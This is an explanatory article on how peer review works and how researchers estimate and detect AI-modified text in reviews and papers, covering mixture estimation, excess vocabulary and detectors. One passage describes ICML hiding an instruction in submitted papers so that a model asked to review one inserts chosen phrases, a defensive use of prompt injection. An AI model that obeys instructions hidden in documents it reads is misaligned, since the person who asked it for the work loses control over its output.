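# AI-modified text in peer reviews and scientific papers, and the reliability of scientific evaluation

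## Peer review and the ways AI text enters it

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a journal publishes it or a conference accepts it. Reviewers, usually unpaid experts in the same field, read a manuscript, report on its strengths and faults, and recommend whether to accept it. Universities and funders consider acceptance when they award jobs and grants, and people outside the field take it as a sign that someone competent has checked the work.

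Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, authors and reviewers have used large language models (LLMs), programs that produce fluent text on request, to help write papers and reviews. AI-modified text is text that an LLM wrote or changed beyond correcting spelling and grammar. Researchers have tried to measure how much of it there is and whether it makes peer review verdicts less reliable. Both efforts depend on how the review process works and what records it leaves.

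### From submission to decision

At a journal, an editor reads each manuscript and may reject it immediately (desk rejection) or send it to reviewers, often two to four. The reviewers write free-form reports. The editor weighs them and accepts the paper, rejects it or asks the authors for changes. A revised paper often goes back to the same reviewers, and the cycle can take months.

Computer science relies more on conferences, which review full papers and carry as much prestige as many journals. Three of the largest in machine learning are the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Each conference sets one submission deadline for all authors and releases all its decisions on one day.

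At ICML 2026, authors submitted papers by 28 January, reviewers bid for the papers they felt able to judge, and they wrote their reviews between 12 February and 12 March. On the review form, they summarised the paper, discussed its strengths and weaknesses, and rated its soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4 each. They also gave an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a confidence score from 1 to 5. A confidence score of 3 means the reviewer did not carefully check the mathematics and other details. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) analysed that year's reviews and found an average confidence just under 3.6, so many reviewers, by their own account, had not checked the details closely.

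Authors then answered the reviews in a rebuttal, the reviewers replied, and the authors could respond once more. Each paper also had an area chair, a senior reviewer who oversees the reviews, leads the reviewers' discussion and writes a metareview that summarizes the case and makes a recommendation. ICML had 1,728 area chairs for 24,661 papers, about 14 papers each. Senior area chairs and the conference's program chairs made the final decisions, and authors received them on 30 April.

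Other venues differ in the details. ICLR lets authors revise the paper itself during the discussion and encourages area chairs to meet reviewers online over borderline papers. ACL Rolling Review is the shared review system of the main language-processing conferences, and its *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* define a complete set as three reviews and one metareview.

### Why most of the data come from OpenReview

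Journals keep most peer review records private. *Nature Communications* is one of the more open journals and publishes reviewers' reports for accepted papers. But Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* that its reviewers give no numerical scores and its rejected papers are not made public. Researchers therefore cannot use these records to test whether AI-written reviews are more generous or let weaker papers through.

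ICLR runs its reviewing on OpenReview, a website that hosts submissions, reviews and discussion. It makes all its review data public, including for rejected papers, and names the authors once the process ends. ICML also uses the site but releases reviews only for accepted papers and for rejected ones whose authors agree, so its public rejections are a self-selected group. Studies of AI in peer review therefore usually use ICLR data, which include several scored reviews of the same paper, for both accepted and rejected papers.

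ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers for 2026. Program chairs desk-rejected 779 papers, authors withdrew 5,042, and the conference accepted 5,355 of the 13,763 that reached a decision. ICLR gives the acceptance rate as 27.4% of all submissions, but the rate among papers that reached a decision was 38.9%. Two studies of the same conference can therefore correctly report very different acceptance rates.

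OpenReview does not keep the version of an ICLR paper that the reviewers first saw, so a criticism can look mistaken only because the authors have since fixed the fault. Fichtl and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting the 2026 papers before the revised versions appeared. The final scores for 2026 do not reflect the discussion between authors and reviewers. During the discussion period, somebody exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the names of many authors, reviewers and area chairs, and the organisers responded by resetting every score to its value before the rebuttals.

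A larger limit is that findings from ICLR may not hold in a field like cardiology. Machine-learning researchers know language models better than most scientists do and work under looser rules. Of the 63 AI conferences that Fichtl and colleagues surveyed, 13 forbid reviewers to use AI, compared with 28 of 48 medical journals.

### The load on reviewers

ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023. Paper Copilot's *ICML statistics*, an unofficial tally, lists 9,653 for 2024 and 12,107 for 2025. The number doubled to 24,661 in 2026. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that NeurIPS submissions grew from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026, and that ICLR 2027 looks set to pass 60,000, about three times the previous year's count. Submissions are also rising at arXiv, a server for manuscripts that need not have passed peer review, where researchers posted 42,000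 new papers in October 2026 (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026).

These submission curves are a poor measure of AI writing because they combine growth caused by AI tools with growth that has other causes. ICLR's organisers note that much of the growth in machine learning came before AI tools could do a substantive part of the research. They also think the tools have sharply reduced the effort needed to produce something that looks like a paper, even for people who cannot verify its claims.

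Expert attention is now spread thinly across submissions. ICML's main track in 2026 drew 90,822 reviews from 17,310 reviewers, a little over five each. Arbuzov and colleagues assume two hours for a proper review, which would put the average reviewer's share above ten hours. Two hours is not generous, since the ICLR papers that Fichtl and colleagues sampled averaged about 15,300 words with appendices. Reading one at 200 words a minute takes some 77 minutes, before checking any proofs or writing the review, though reviewers are allowed to skip appendices and many do. The supply of reviewers is also lagging, and about a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, notes that much of the work falls on graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors, who are already overburdened.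 When Kim and colleagues surveyed ICML's reviewers, those who had used AI in ways the conference forbade often blamed their workload.

### Four levels of AI involvement

Saying that a reviewer "used AI" can mean very different things. In an invented example, a paper's new method beats an older one by 0.4 points on a standard test, but the authors ran each method only three times, and scores vary slightly between runs. The table shows one reviewer's comment on that weakness under four ways of producing a review.

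| Level | What the person gives the model | The sentence in the review | Who supplies the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Nothing | "They beat the old method by 0.4 but only ran it three times, could easily be luck." | The reviewer |
| AI-polished | The finished review, with a request to improve the wording | "The reported gain of 0.4 points rests on three runs per method and may reflect chance." | The reviewer |
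| AI-expanded | Short notes: "3 runs only, gain maybe luck, weak reject" | "While the 0.4-point gain is promising, three runs per method are insufficient to establish significance. The authors should add runs and test on further datasets." | The reviewer for the main fault and the verdict, the model for the rest |
| AI-generated | The paper, with a request for a review | "The method is well motivated and the results are strong, though additional baselines would strengthen the evaluation." | The model |

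The polished sentence is worded very differently from the original, and a measurement of AI text may well count it, but the reviewer found the fault and stands behind the criticism. The expanded version calls the gain promising and mentions further datasets, and neither remark came from the reviewer. The area chair cannot tell which remarks came from someone who had read the paper. ICML's more permissive rule for 2026 makes this distinction, allowing reviewers to polish their text with a model but not to have a model draft it.

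The AI-generated sentence in the table does not mention the three runs, but that is specific to this example. A strong model might notice them when a tired reviewer does not, and experiments are needed to determine whether models do so reliably. The level of AI involvement shows where a judgement came from, not how good it is.

AI can also shape a review without leaving any AI text in it, and measurements of wording miss this influence. For example, a reviewer may ask a model to list a paper's weaknesses and then describe them in their own words. Among the uses that ICML reviewers reported to Kim and colleagues, help with understanding the paper (66.5%) was nearly as common as polishing the reviewer's own text (73.8%).

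The same four levels apply to papers. Authors can have a model smooth the English of a study they carried out themselves, write a results section from their notes, or produce the idea, analysis and prose. AI text can also enter through rebuttals and metareviews. Organisers sometimes add it openly. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave each of 22,977 papers one labelled AI-generated review alongside at least two human reviews.

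### Two separate questions

The AI share is the estimated fraction of a body of text that is AI-modified. Truth-coupling is how strongly peer review verdicts depend on whether a paper's claims are true and its methods sound. When truth-coupling is low, a seriously flawed paper is about as likely to be accepted as a sound one. The term comes from *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026), which formalizes it as the correlation between a paper's score and its underlying merit, including novelty and generality as well as correctness. Correctness is the easier part to test, since a researcher can plant an error in a paper and see whether its scores fall.

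A high AI share does not imply low truth-coupling. For example, suppose human reviewers recommend rejecting 70% of papers with a serious error and 40% of papers without one. The 30-point gap is a crude measure of truth-coupling. If reviewers then use AI to polish 60% of all reviews without changing their content, the AI share is 60% and the gap is still 30 points.

Suppose instead that reviewers hand 20% of reviews entirely to a model that recommends rejection for 30% of papers, flawed or not. Then 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62% of reviews of flawed papers recommend rejection, compared with 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 30 = 38% for sound papers, so the gap shrinks to 24 points. If the model recommends rejection for 90% of flawed papers and 40% of sound ones, the gap widens to 34 points. The AI share is 20% in both cases, so an estimate of the amount of AI text cannot show whether evaluation has become worse.

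### Four statistical terms

Kim and colleagues worked with ICML's organisers on a randomised experiment. They took 16,877 papers whose authors would accept reviewers with limited AI help, and moved a random tenth of them to reviewers whom the conference had barred from using AI. Choosing the papers at random meant that the two groups did not differ systematically in anything else. If reviewers had chosen for themselves whether to use AI, the busiest might have chosen it, and the researchers could not have separated the effect of AI from the effect of being busy.

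In the ICML experiment, reviews of papers open to AI-assisted reviewers were on average 250 characters longer (95% confidence interval 204 to 296). The method used to calculate such an interval captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The interval is well above zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference.

In the larger ICML group, papers' average scores had a mean of 3.32 and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) of 0.72, so most papers fell between about 2.6 and 4.0 on the six-point scale. Raising every score by 0.1 would shift the mean by about a seventh of a standard deviation.

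Fichtl and colleagues had language models score 50 ICLR papers and compared the results with the human reviewers' average score for each paper. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave a mean score of 6.8, far above the reviewers' 4.3, but its scores correlated with theirs at 0.62, so it tended to give higher scores to the papers they preferred. Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave a mean of 7.9, and its scores had almost no linear relation to the reviewers', with a correlation of −0.01.

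Human review scores are themselves unreliable. *Rejoinder* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania, treats peer review as an attempt to estimate a paper's quality from noisy measurements. In 2014, NeurIPS had two independent committees review the same 166 papers, and the committees' average scores correlated at 0.55. The second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted, and a repeat in 2021 gave nearly the same result. These experiments measured only agreement between reviewers, who can agree on a flawed paper when they miss the same error.

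## Estimating the AI-modified share of a body of text

The word "meticulous" in a single review is almost no evidence of who wrote it, because people used the word long before ChatGPT, but its frequency across thousands of reviews is much more informative. In reviews for ICLR 2024, the first ICLR whose reviewers could use ChatGPT, a sentence was 34.7 times as likely to contain "meticulous" as a sentence in earlier ICLR reviews. The factor was 11.2 for "intricate" and 9.8 for "commendable".

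Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, counted these words and proposed a way to use shifts in their frequency to estimate α, the AI-modified share of a whole collection. The method does not classify individual reviews. At least three studies from 2026 have reused it.

### The mixture method, step by step

The method needs text that people certainly wrote and AI text of the same kind. For the human text, Liang and colleagues took 40,132 reviews from ICLR 2018 to 2022, all written before ChatGPT was released. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4 write reviews, giving it the text of papers and instructions for reviewing them.

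Next they split both sets into sentences and counted adjectives. They left out technical terms, using the keywords that authors had supplied with their papers, because those follow the topic of a paper and not the style of a reviewer. For each remaining adjective t they calculated two rates:

p(t) = human sentences containing t ÷ all human sentences

q(t) = AI sentences containing t ÷ all AI sentences

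From these rates they calculated P(x), the probability of a sentence x if a person had written it. P(x) is the product of p(t) for every listed adjective in the sentence and 1 − p(t) for every listed adjective absent from it. Q(x) is the same product with the AI rates. Multiplying assumes that adjectives occur independently, which is not quite true, since a reviewer who uses "intricate" is probably more likely to use "meticulous" too.

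Finally, they treated the collection under study as a mixture in which a fraction α of the sentences follows the AI pattern and the rest follows the human one:

(1 − α)P + αQ

Each value of α makes the observed sentences more or less probable. The estimate is the value that makes them most probable, which is the one that maximizes the log-likelihood

L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)]

where the sum runs over all sentences xᵢ. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation. A computer can do it by trying values of α from 0 to 1 and keeping the best.

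### One word, worked through

Suppose an adjective appears in 0.1% of human sentences, 3.5% of AI sentences, and 0.45% of the sentences in the collection under study. If the collection has 10,000 sentences, 45 contain the word, compared with about 10 if people had written everything and about 350 if a model had. If the AI share α is 10%, about 9 of the 9,000 human sentences and 35 of the 1,000 AI sentences would contain it, for a total of 44, close to the 45 observed.

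With a single word, the likelihood is highest where the expected rate equals the observed rate f. Solving f = (1 − α)p + αq for α gives

α = (f − p) / (q − p) = (0.45 − 0.1) / (3.5 − 0.1) = 10.3%

The count of 45 is partly due to chance. In 95% of samples like this one, it would fall between about 32 and 58, which corresponds to an α between 6.5% and 14.1%. Using more words and more sentences narrows this range. For the 27,992 reviews of ICLR 2024, Liang and colleagues report an interval of only ±0.2 percentage points.

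That interval accounts only for sampling error. Suppose reviewers have read so much AI text that they now use the adjective in 0.2% of the sentences they write themselves. The estimated AI share is then (0.45 − 0.2) / (3.5 − 0.2) = 7.6%. A researcher who still used the old human rate would report 10.3%, overstating the share by more than a third. Even a collection a hundred times larger would not reduce this error.

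### Tests on mixtures of known composition

Liang and colleagues tested the accuracy of the estimates on collections of reviews with a known AI share. They mixed AI-generated reviews, in proportions from 0 to 25%, into ICLR 2023 reviews that people had written before ChatGPT's release and that had not been used to set the word rates. The estimates stayed within 1.8 percentage points of the true share. On reviews from NeurIPS 2022 and the 2022 Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL), they stayed within 2.4 points, even though all the word rates came from ICLR.

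The table shows the ICLR 2023 results along with three harder tests. In the first, the AI reviews came from a differently worded prompt. In the second, a model expanded short outlines into full reviews. In the third, the word rates came from GPT-3.5 and the AI text from the newer GPT-4.

| True AI share | Standard test | Different prompt | Expanded outlines | GPT-3.5 rates, GPT-4 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
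| 0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 6.2% | 5.8% | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| 15% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 14.7% | 19.7% |
| 20% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 18.7% | 24.4% |
| 25% | 23.3% | 22.2% | 22.7% | 28.9% |

Text with no AI in it still gets an estimate of 1.6%, so a result of 1% or 2% is not evidence of AI use. In the standard test, the estimate also rises by only about 0.87 points for each point of real AI share. This makes little difference at a true share of 25%. If the same slope held, a true share of 60% would be estimated at about 54%, but Liang and colleagues tested nothing above 25%, so any estimate of half or more is an extrapolation.

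The same study also tested the more obvious approach of classifying each sentence as human or AI and counting the positives. Estimates from a classifier trained on the same reviews were off by up to 6.2 percentage points on ICLR and 11.2 on NeurIPS. Two ready-made detectors were useless for this because one labelled about 99% of sentences as AI and the other 0.2%, whatever the true share.

Using adjectives rather than another part of speech affects the estimates more than their narrow intervals suggest. For ICLR 2024, Liang and colleagues estimated 10.6% with adjectives, 9.1% with adverbs, 12.5% with nouns and 13.5% with verbs. For the 2023 conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), the estimates ranged from 11.7% with adverbs to 25.5% with nouns. Adjectives were the most stable choice in the tests, which is a good reason to prefer the adjective estimate of 16.9%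 for EMNLP, but that stability does not justify the estimate's stated uncertainty of 0.5 points.

### Which kinds of AI use the estimate includes

When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT fix typos and grammar in human-written reviews, the estimated AI-modified share rose only slightly, from 1.5% to 2.2% at ICLR 2023 and by 0.6 and 0.7 points at the other two conferences. The estimate for the actual ICLR reviews rose by nine points between 2023 and 2024, so proofreading cannot account for that increase.

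Reviews that a model expanded from a person's notes count almost fully toward the estimated AI-modified share. Liang and colleagues condensed human reviews into outlines and had a model expand them into full reviews. When these reviews made up 25% of a collection, the method estimated the AI-modified share at 22.7% for ICLR, 20.6% for NeurIPS and 20.5% for CoRL. The method therefore cannot distinguish a reviewer who had a model expand five real criticisms from one who pasted in the paper and asked for a verdict. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this and say they do not believe that many reviewers had ChatGPT write whole reviews.

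AI-polished reviews make the estimate harder to interpret. A model that rewords a finished review probably adds some of the adjectives it overuses, but fewer than it would in a review it wrote itself. Suppose polishing raises the adjective from the worked example to 1.8% of sentences. If a model had polished every review in a collection, the estimate would be (1.8 − 0.1) / (3.5 − 0.1) = 50%, even though the share of reviews that a model touched is 100% and the share whose content came from one is 0%. Such reviews are not rare, since polishing was the most common use of AI that ICML reviewers reported in 2026.

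To measure AI polishing, researchers can instead build the AI reference from human text that AI has reworded. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) used existing word rates of this type, taken from computer-science abstracts and AI paraphrases of them. It applied these rates to both papers and reviews, although reviews and abstracts differ in vocabulary even without AI use.

The choice of reference text can greatly change the estimated share. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) compares two mixture studies of computer-science abstracts from early 2024, which estimated shares of 35% and 18%. It attributes the difference to the prompts and models used to generate the AI text.

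Readers also need to know what a percentage refers to, because a headline could correctly report either the share of sentences written by AI or the share of reviews containing AI text. The main estimates from Liang and colleagues are shares of sentences. If 100 reviews have 20 sentences each, and a model wrote two sentences in each review, then AI wrote 10% of the sentences, but 100% of the reviews contain AI text.

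### Excess vocabulary

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) uses no AI text, which avoids the problem of choosing it. The method is adapted from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths in a pandemic year with the number predicted from earlier years. Kobak and colleagues applied the same comparison to word frequencies in 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research.

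For each word they calculated the share of abstracts that contained it each year. To predict the share in 2024 without language models, they drew a straight line through 2021 and 2022:

expected 2024 share = 2022 share + 2 × (2022 share − 2021 share)

A word's excess is the gap between its observed share f and its expected share p. The researchers left 2023 out of the prediction because models might already have affected that year's text. If a word had been falling, they held its expected share at the 2022 level to avoid overstating the excess. In 2024, "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. The share for "potential", a much more common word, was 5.2 percentage points above the prediction.

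If only language models can explain the extra 5.2 points, then models must have worked on at least 5.2% of the abstracts. The true figure is probably higher, because the method misses abstracts that a model edited without using "potential" and edited abstracts that would have contained the word anyway.

The mixture equation leads to the same result. Holzwarth and colleagues start from α = (f − p) / (q − p), where the shares now refer to whole documents. Nobody knows q, the share of AI-edited documents that contain the word, but it cannot exceed 1. Putting 1 in its place gives

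α ≥ (f − p) / (1 − p) ≥ f − p

In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of the biomedical abstracts that Holzwarth and colleagues studied, compared with an expected 33%. The 17-point gap is a lower bound on the share of abstracts modified with AI. Dividing the gap by 1 − 0.33 raises this bound to 25%, because a third of the AI-modified abstracts would have contained "these" anyway.

Counting abstracts that contain at least one word from a set raises the lower bound further, since an abstract that lacks one marker word may contain another. Kobak and colleagues found an excess of 13.6 percentage points with a set of 291 rare words and 13.4 with a separate set of ten common words, so they reported that language models had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts.

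Good evidence suggests that this excess is not ordinary change in the language. Between 2013 and 2019, no single word exceeded its expected share by more than one percentage point in any year. The pandemic produced larger jumps, but in words like "coronavirus" and "respiratory" that describe a paper's subject. In 2024, almost all the excess words were style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs.

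A lower bound can be far below the true share, so Holzwarth and colleagues tried to tighten it. They looked for a set of markers so broad that nearly every AI-edited text would contain at least one, which would bring q close to 1 and make the lower bound an approximate estimate. If the set is too broad, however, nearly every human text also contains a marker, and there is no excess left to measure. They tested sets of different sizes, discarded those with large statistical errors, and kept the one that gave the highest bound. For abstracts from 2024, this gave 31%, more than double the figure from Kobak and colleagues, although the two collections of papers differed somewhat.

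Holzwarth and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated documents and recovered the true share to within two percentage points. But the simulation supplied the human word rates directly, so it did not test whether a line fitted to 2018–2022 data still predicts human writing in 2025. It also used the same word rates for every AI text, whereas some real authors remove words like "delve".

Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, ran several versions of the calculation on the same 398,296 abstracts from Korean journals. For 2026, the excess use of the best single word gave a lower bound of 16.1%, a set of words gave 33.0%, and the procedure from Holzwarth and colleagues gave 72.1%. Someone who compares a single-word figure for one country with a Holzwarth-type figure for another could therefore mistake a difference in method for a difference in AI use.

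Lee also ran a placebo test, calculating the excess for years before ChatGPT, when it should have been zero. He found up to 2.2 points for single words and up to 2.9 for sets. To avoid picking words that were high by chance, he chose the set using half of the journals and measured it on the other half. The method can therefore produce an excess of two or three points by accident, but 33 points is far beyond that. Lee cites an objection by Topaz and Bahl that a change in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of how many people use AI. The placebo years answer part of this objection by showing how large the error is when there is no AI text, but they cannot show how an excess of 33 points converts into a number of authors who used AI.

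### New models with new favourite words

"Delve" is the best-known marker of AI writing, but it now barely works as one. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that the word was almost absent from papers before 2023, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025, likely because developers updated their models and authors learned that the word looked suspicious.

*Beyond Via* (Geng, Dong and Poibeau, 2026) compared word choice across models by having models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic rewrite 2,000 arXiv abstracts from January to October 2022. The newer models had dropped "delve" and "intricate". In real arXiv abstracts, "together" became rarer and then quickly more common, probably because older and newer models use the word at different rates. Most of the tested models use "furthermore" often, but OpenAI's GPT-5 nano does not, and the word's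 frequency in real abstracts has recently fallen back close to its old trend.

This kind of drift can make a mixture estimate badly wrong. In the worked example, suppose the observed rate is still 0.45%, but reviewers have moved to a model that uses the adjective in only 1.0% of its sentences. The true AI share is then (0.45 − 0.1) / (1.0 − 0.1) = 39%. A researcher still using the old AI rate of 3.5% would estimate 10% and might conclude that AI use had levelled off.

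Estimates can also be too high. Those based on GPT-3.5 word rates overestimated the share of GPT-4 text by up to 4.7 points on ICLR reviews and 5.4 on NeurIPS reviews (last column of the table). Readers should therefore check the name and date of the reference model before trusting a mixture estimate, and be wary of any trend over several years that rests on a single reference model.

Geng and colleagues propose using many reference models at once. For each word, they divide the observed frequency by the frequency predicted from the trend before ChatGPT. For each model and prompt, they also divide the word's frequency in the output by its frequency in the human originals. Then they search for the combination of human text and models that best reproduces the observed ratios across all words. The method can track changes in which models authors use, provided those models are on the list. It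 is harder to estimate each model's share, because models that favour the same words are nearly interchangeable in the calculation.

The excess-vocabulary method doesn't need a reference sample of AI text, but its list of marker words goes out of date. Holzwarth and colleagues confirmed that almost all of their 379 marker words from 2024 were still elevated in 2025, but Lee found that the Korean markers changed between 2025 and 2026 as new models arrived. If researchers keep using an old list, their lower bound on the AI-modified share can fall while AI use rises.

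Asking a model for a new list of marker words does not work well. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) tracked 80 terms suspected of being LLM-associated in the full text of articles from MDPI, a large open-access publisher. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of articles containing "underscores" rose from 0.8% to 22.8%, but several words that ChatGPT had proposed as markers, such as "thus" and "moreover", had become less common.

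*Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found that abstracts since 2022 also use longer words and sentences with a flatter grammatical structure, and that these features did not all change at the same time. Methods that count marker words do not detect text whose author has removed those words but kept the sentence structure.

### People who write like the models

Estimates of both kinds assume that human writing has followed its earlier trends. Spontaneous speech, which people don't run through a chatbot, gives some reason to doubt this. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) analysed 22.1 million words from unscripted science and technology podcasts. Words that language models overuse became moderately more common after 2022, while synonyms that models do not overuse showed no clear trend. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken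 communication* (2024) found an abrupt rise in words such as "delve" in podcasts and academic talks after ChatGPT's release.

People who speak this way may also write this way, and the excess-vocabulary method then counts each borrowed word as evidence of AI. This can push its estimate above the true share, so "at least 13.5%" is a lower bound only if human habits have not changed. Kobak and colleagues expect imitation to have a much smaller and slower effect than direct editing, and Holzwarth and colleagues agree, but neither group measured it. Holzwarth and colleagues also point out that some writers now avoid AI-sounding words, which pushes estimates down, and it is unclear which effect is stronger. Changing habits also make the straight-line prediction less trustworthy each year, because it estimates how people would write today if ChatGPT had never existed from data that end in 2022.

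Lee examined whether old and new vocabulary appeared in the same abstracts. If authors picked up new words from each other one at a time, they should mostly keep their old ones. In 2026, though, only 7.3% of the abstracts that contained a rising marker also contained a plain Korean verb common in older abstracts, compared with 12.7% of other abstracts. The new vocabulary was replacing the old a whole document at a time, which fits editing by a model better than gradual borrowing. Lee notes that an author who had adopted the entire style would produce the same pattern.

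### Changes of topic and differences between groups

A word can also become more common because researchers have started to study something new. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) examined the words whose use in papers had changed most and traced some of the changes to new topics and others to AI writing. Removing technical terms helps separate the two causes, but not completely, because words like "robust" and "comprehensive" may describe a real property of a method or may only be a choice of style.

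Lee tested in two ways whether a change in topic could explain his Korean result. When he kept only the words that three language models all classified as style, the excess for 2026 dropped from 33.0 points to 14.7. When he paired each 2026 abstract with the most similar older abstract from the same journal, the excess was 34.1 points. The pairing is the better test, because deleting words lowers the excess even when topics have not changed, as fewer abstracts contain any of the remaining words. Topic probably explains some of the Korean shift, but not most of it.

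Groups of authors also differ in their writing habits, and a common baseline makes those differences look like AI use. Suppose authors in one field used the example adjective in 0.3% of their sentences before ChatGPT, while the baseline for all fields is 0.1%. The formula gives (0.3 − 0.1) / (3.5 − 0.1) = 5.9% AI text for that field, even if its authors use no AI.

Such differences are large in practice and are not always in the expected direction. In 2022, 92% of the biomedical papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one of the markers that Holzwarth and colleagues used to compare countries, compared with 79% of those from other countries. Holzwarth and colleagues avoided the problem by extending each group's own trend. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) sets out a direct test for the mixture method. The test estimates the AI share of each country and field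 twice, once with a common baseline and once with the group's own. It does the same for papers from 2021, when any AI share above zero must be an error.

### Why a corpus estimate should not label a single text

Some researchers estimate α for one document at a time. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) does this for papers, and cites earlier tests in which the error was below 3.5%. Errors measured on large collections do not apply to a single text, which has too few sentences for random variation to average out.

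The problem is worse for reviews, which are much shorter than papers. Suppose a researcher calls a review AI-modified whenever its own α exceeds 0.15. Suppose also, for simplicity, that all marker adjectives form one group, which appears in 5% of human sentences and 30% of AI sentences. For a review of 20 sentences, α is then the share of sentences with a marker, minus 5%, divided by 25%. One such sentence gives an α of 0, and a second raises it to 0.2, above the threshold.

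About 26% of 20-sentence reviews written without AI help would contain two or more of these sentences, so the threshold would label them as AI-modified. Applying the same word rates to 1,000 such reviews together would give an estimated AI-modified share, α, within about 1.2 percentage points of zero.

The full method uses many adjectives, each with its own rate, and should do better than this. How much better depends on the length of the reviews and the threshold. A researcher can find out by applying the rule to reviews written before ChatGPT's release and counting how many it flags.

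## Deciding whether one review or paper was written by AI

An author who suspects that a chatbot wrote one of their reviews cannot find out from an estimate of AI use across a whole collection. Detectors are programs that try to label a single text as human, AI or mixed from its wording alone. Some measure how predictable the text is to a language model, and others learn from large numbers of human and AI examples. In 2026, ICML instead hid an instruction in the submitted papers so that a model asked to review one would include two chosen phrases in its answer.

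### How predictable the words are

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one, usually a likely one. Its text therefore tends to look unsurprising to a similar model. The simplest detector of this type, LogLikelihood, runs a text through a model and averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual words:

score = (1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

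Here n is the number of words, and p is the probability of word i given all the words before it. If the four words of one phrase have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, their average logarithm is −0.70. A second phrase with probabilities of 0.5, 0.02, 0.3 and 0.05 averages −2.20. The detector treats the first phrase as more likely to be AI text. Researchers often convert this average to perplexity, which is e raised to minus the average, or 2.0 for the first phrase and 9.0 for the second.

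People write predictable sentences too, especially in reviews, where "the paper is well written" is a stock phrase. Two newer detectors try to correct for this. Fast-DetectGPT compares the probability of each word with those of other words a model might have put there, so a likely word counts for little where few others would fit. Binoculars compares how improbable the text is under one model with how improbable a related model's predictions are under that same model. All three detectors are open-source and need no training on AI text, but the user has to choose a threshold, the score beyond which a text counts as AI-written.

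### Classifiers trained on examples

In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained a small neural network to tell human reviews from AI ones, using human reviews from ICLR 2021 and an equal number written by a DeepSeek model. The network then flagged 2 of 1,937 reviews from ICLR 2022 and none of 1,887 from ICLR 2023. Reviewers in both rounds could not yet have used ChatGPT, so the false positive rate was low, but these tests give little evidence of how often the network misses AI-written reviews. All the AI reviews in training came from one model and one prompt, and Shen and Wang acknowledge that the network may not recognise text from other models.

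Commercial detectors use the same idea with far more data. Pangram pairs human texts with closely matching AI texts, so that its classifier cannot rely on the topic. It also trains the classifier further on human texts that it mistook for AI, to push false positives towards zero. Its competitor GPTZero publishes less about its method. Epoch AI, a research group that tested both products in June 2026, says GPTZero measures how predictable a text is and how much that predictability varies within the text, while others describe it as a trained neural classifier.

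Pangram's version 3 uses EditLens, a model that estimates how much AI has changed a text. Its developers trained it on the distance between edited texts and their human originals. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) lists its five categories: fully human, lightly, moderately or heavily AI-edited, and fully AI-generated. Emi, who works for Pangram, also reports a control run on all ICLR 2022 reviews. EditLens labelled about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited, 1 in 5,000 as moderately edited, 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully AI-generated.

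### Five detectors on 50,156 reviews

Most real uses of AI lie between the human and AI extremes, and Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, designed their test around them. They started with 3,499 human reviews from conferences between 2013 and 2017 and had language models produce other versions for the same papers:

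- For AI-generated reviews, a model received the paper and the conference's guidelines, sometimes with extra advice on good reviewing.
- For AI-expanded reviews, a model first reduced a human review to its key points, 163 words on average. A model then wrote these out with the paper at hand, which produced 679 words on average.
- For AI-polished reviews, a model improved the wording of a human review without seeing the paper. The researchers told it to keep the content and discarded any result more than 1.25 times as long as the original.

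An easier set of 18,122 reviews came from two models, with one prompt for each level. A harder set of 26,535 came from five models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with at least four prompts for each level. The researchers disguised the remaining 2,000 texts to avoid detection, and every detector then missed more AI-generated reviews.

The table shows the percentage of reviews in the harder set that each detector labelled "AI". Pangram and GPTZero also have a "Mixed" label, which Saha and colleagues did not count as an accusation.

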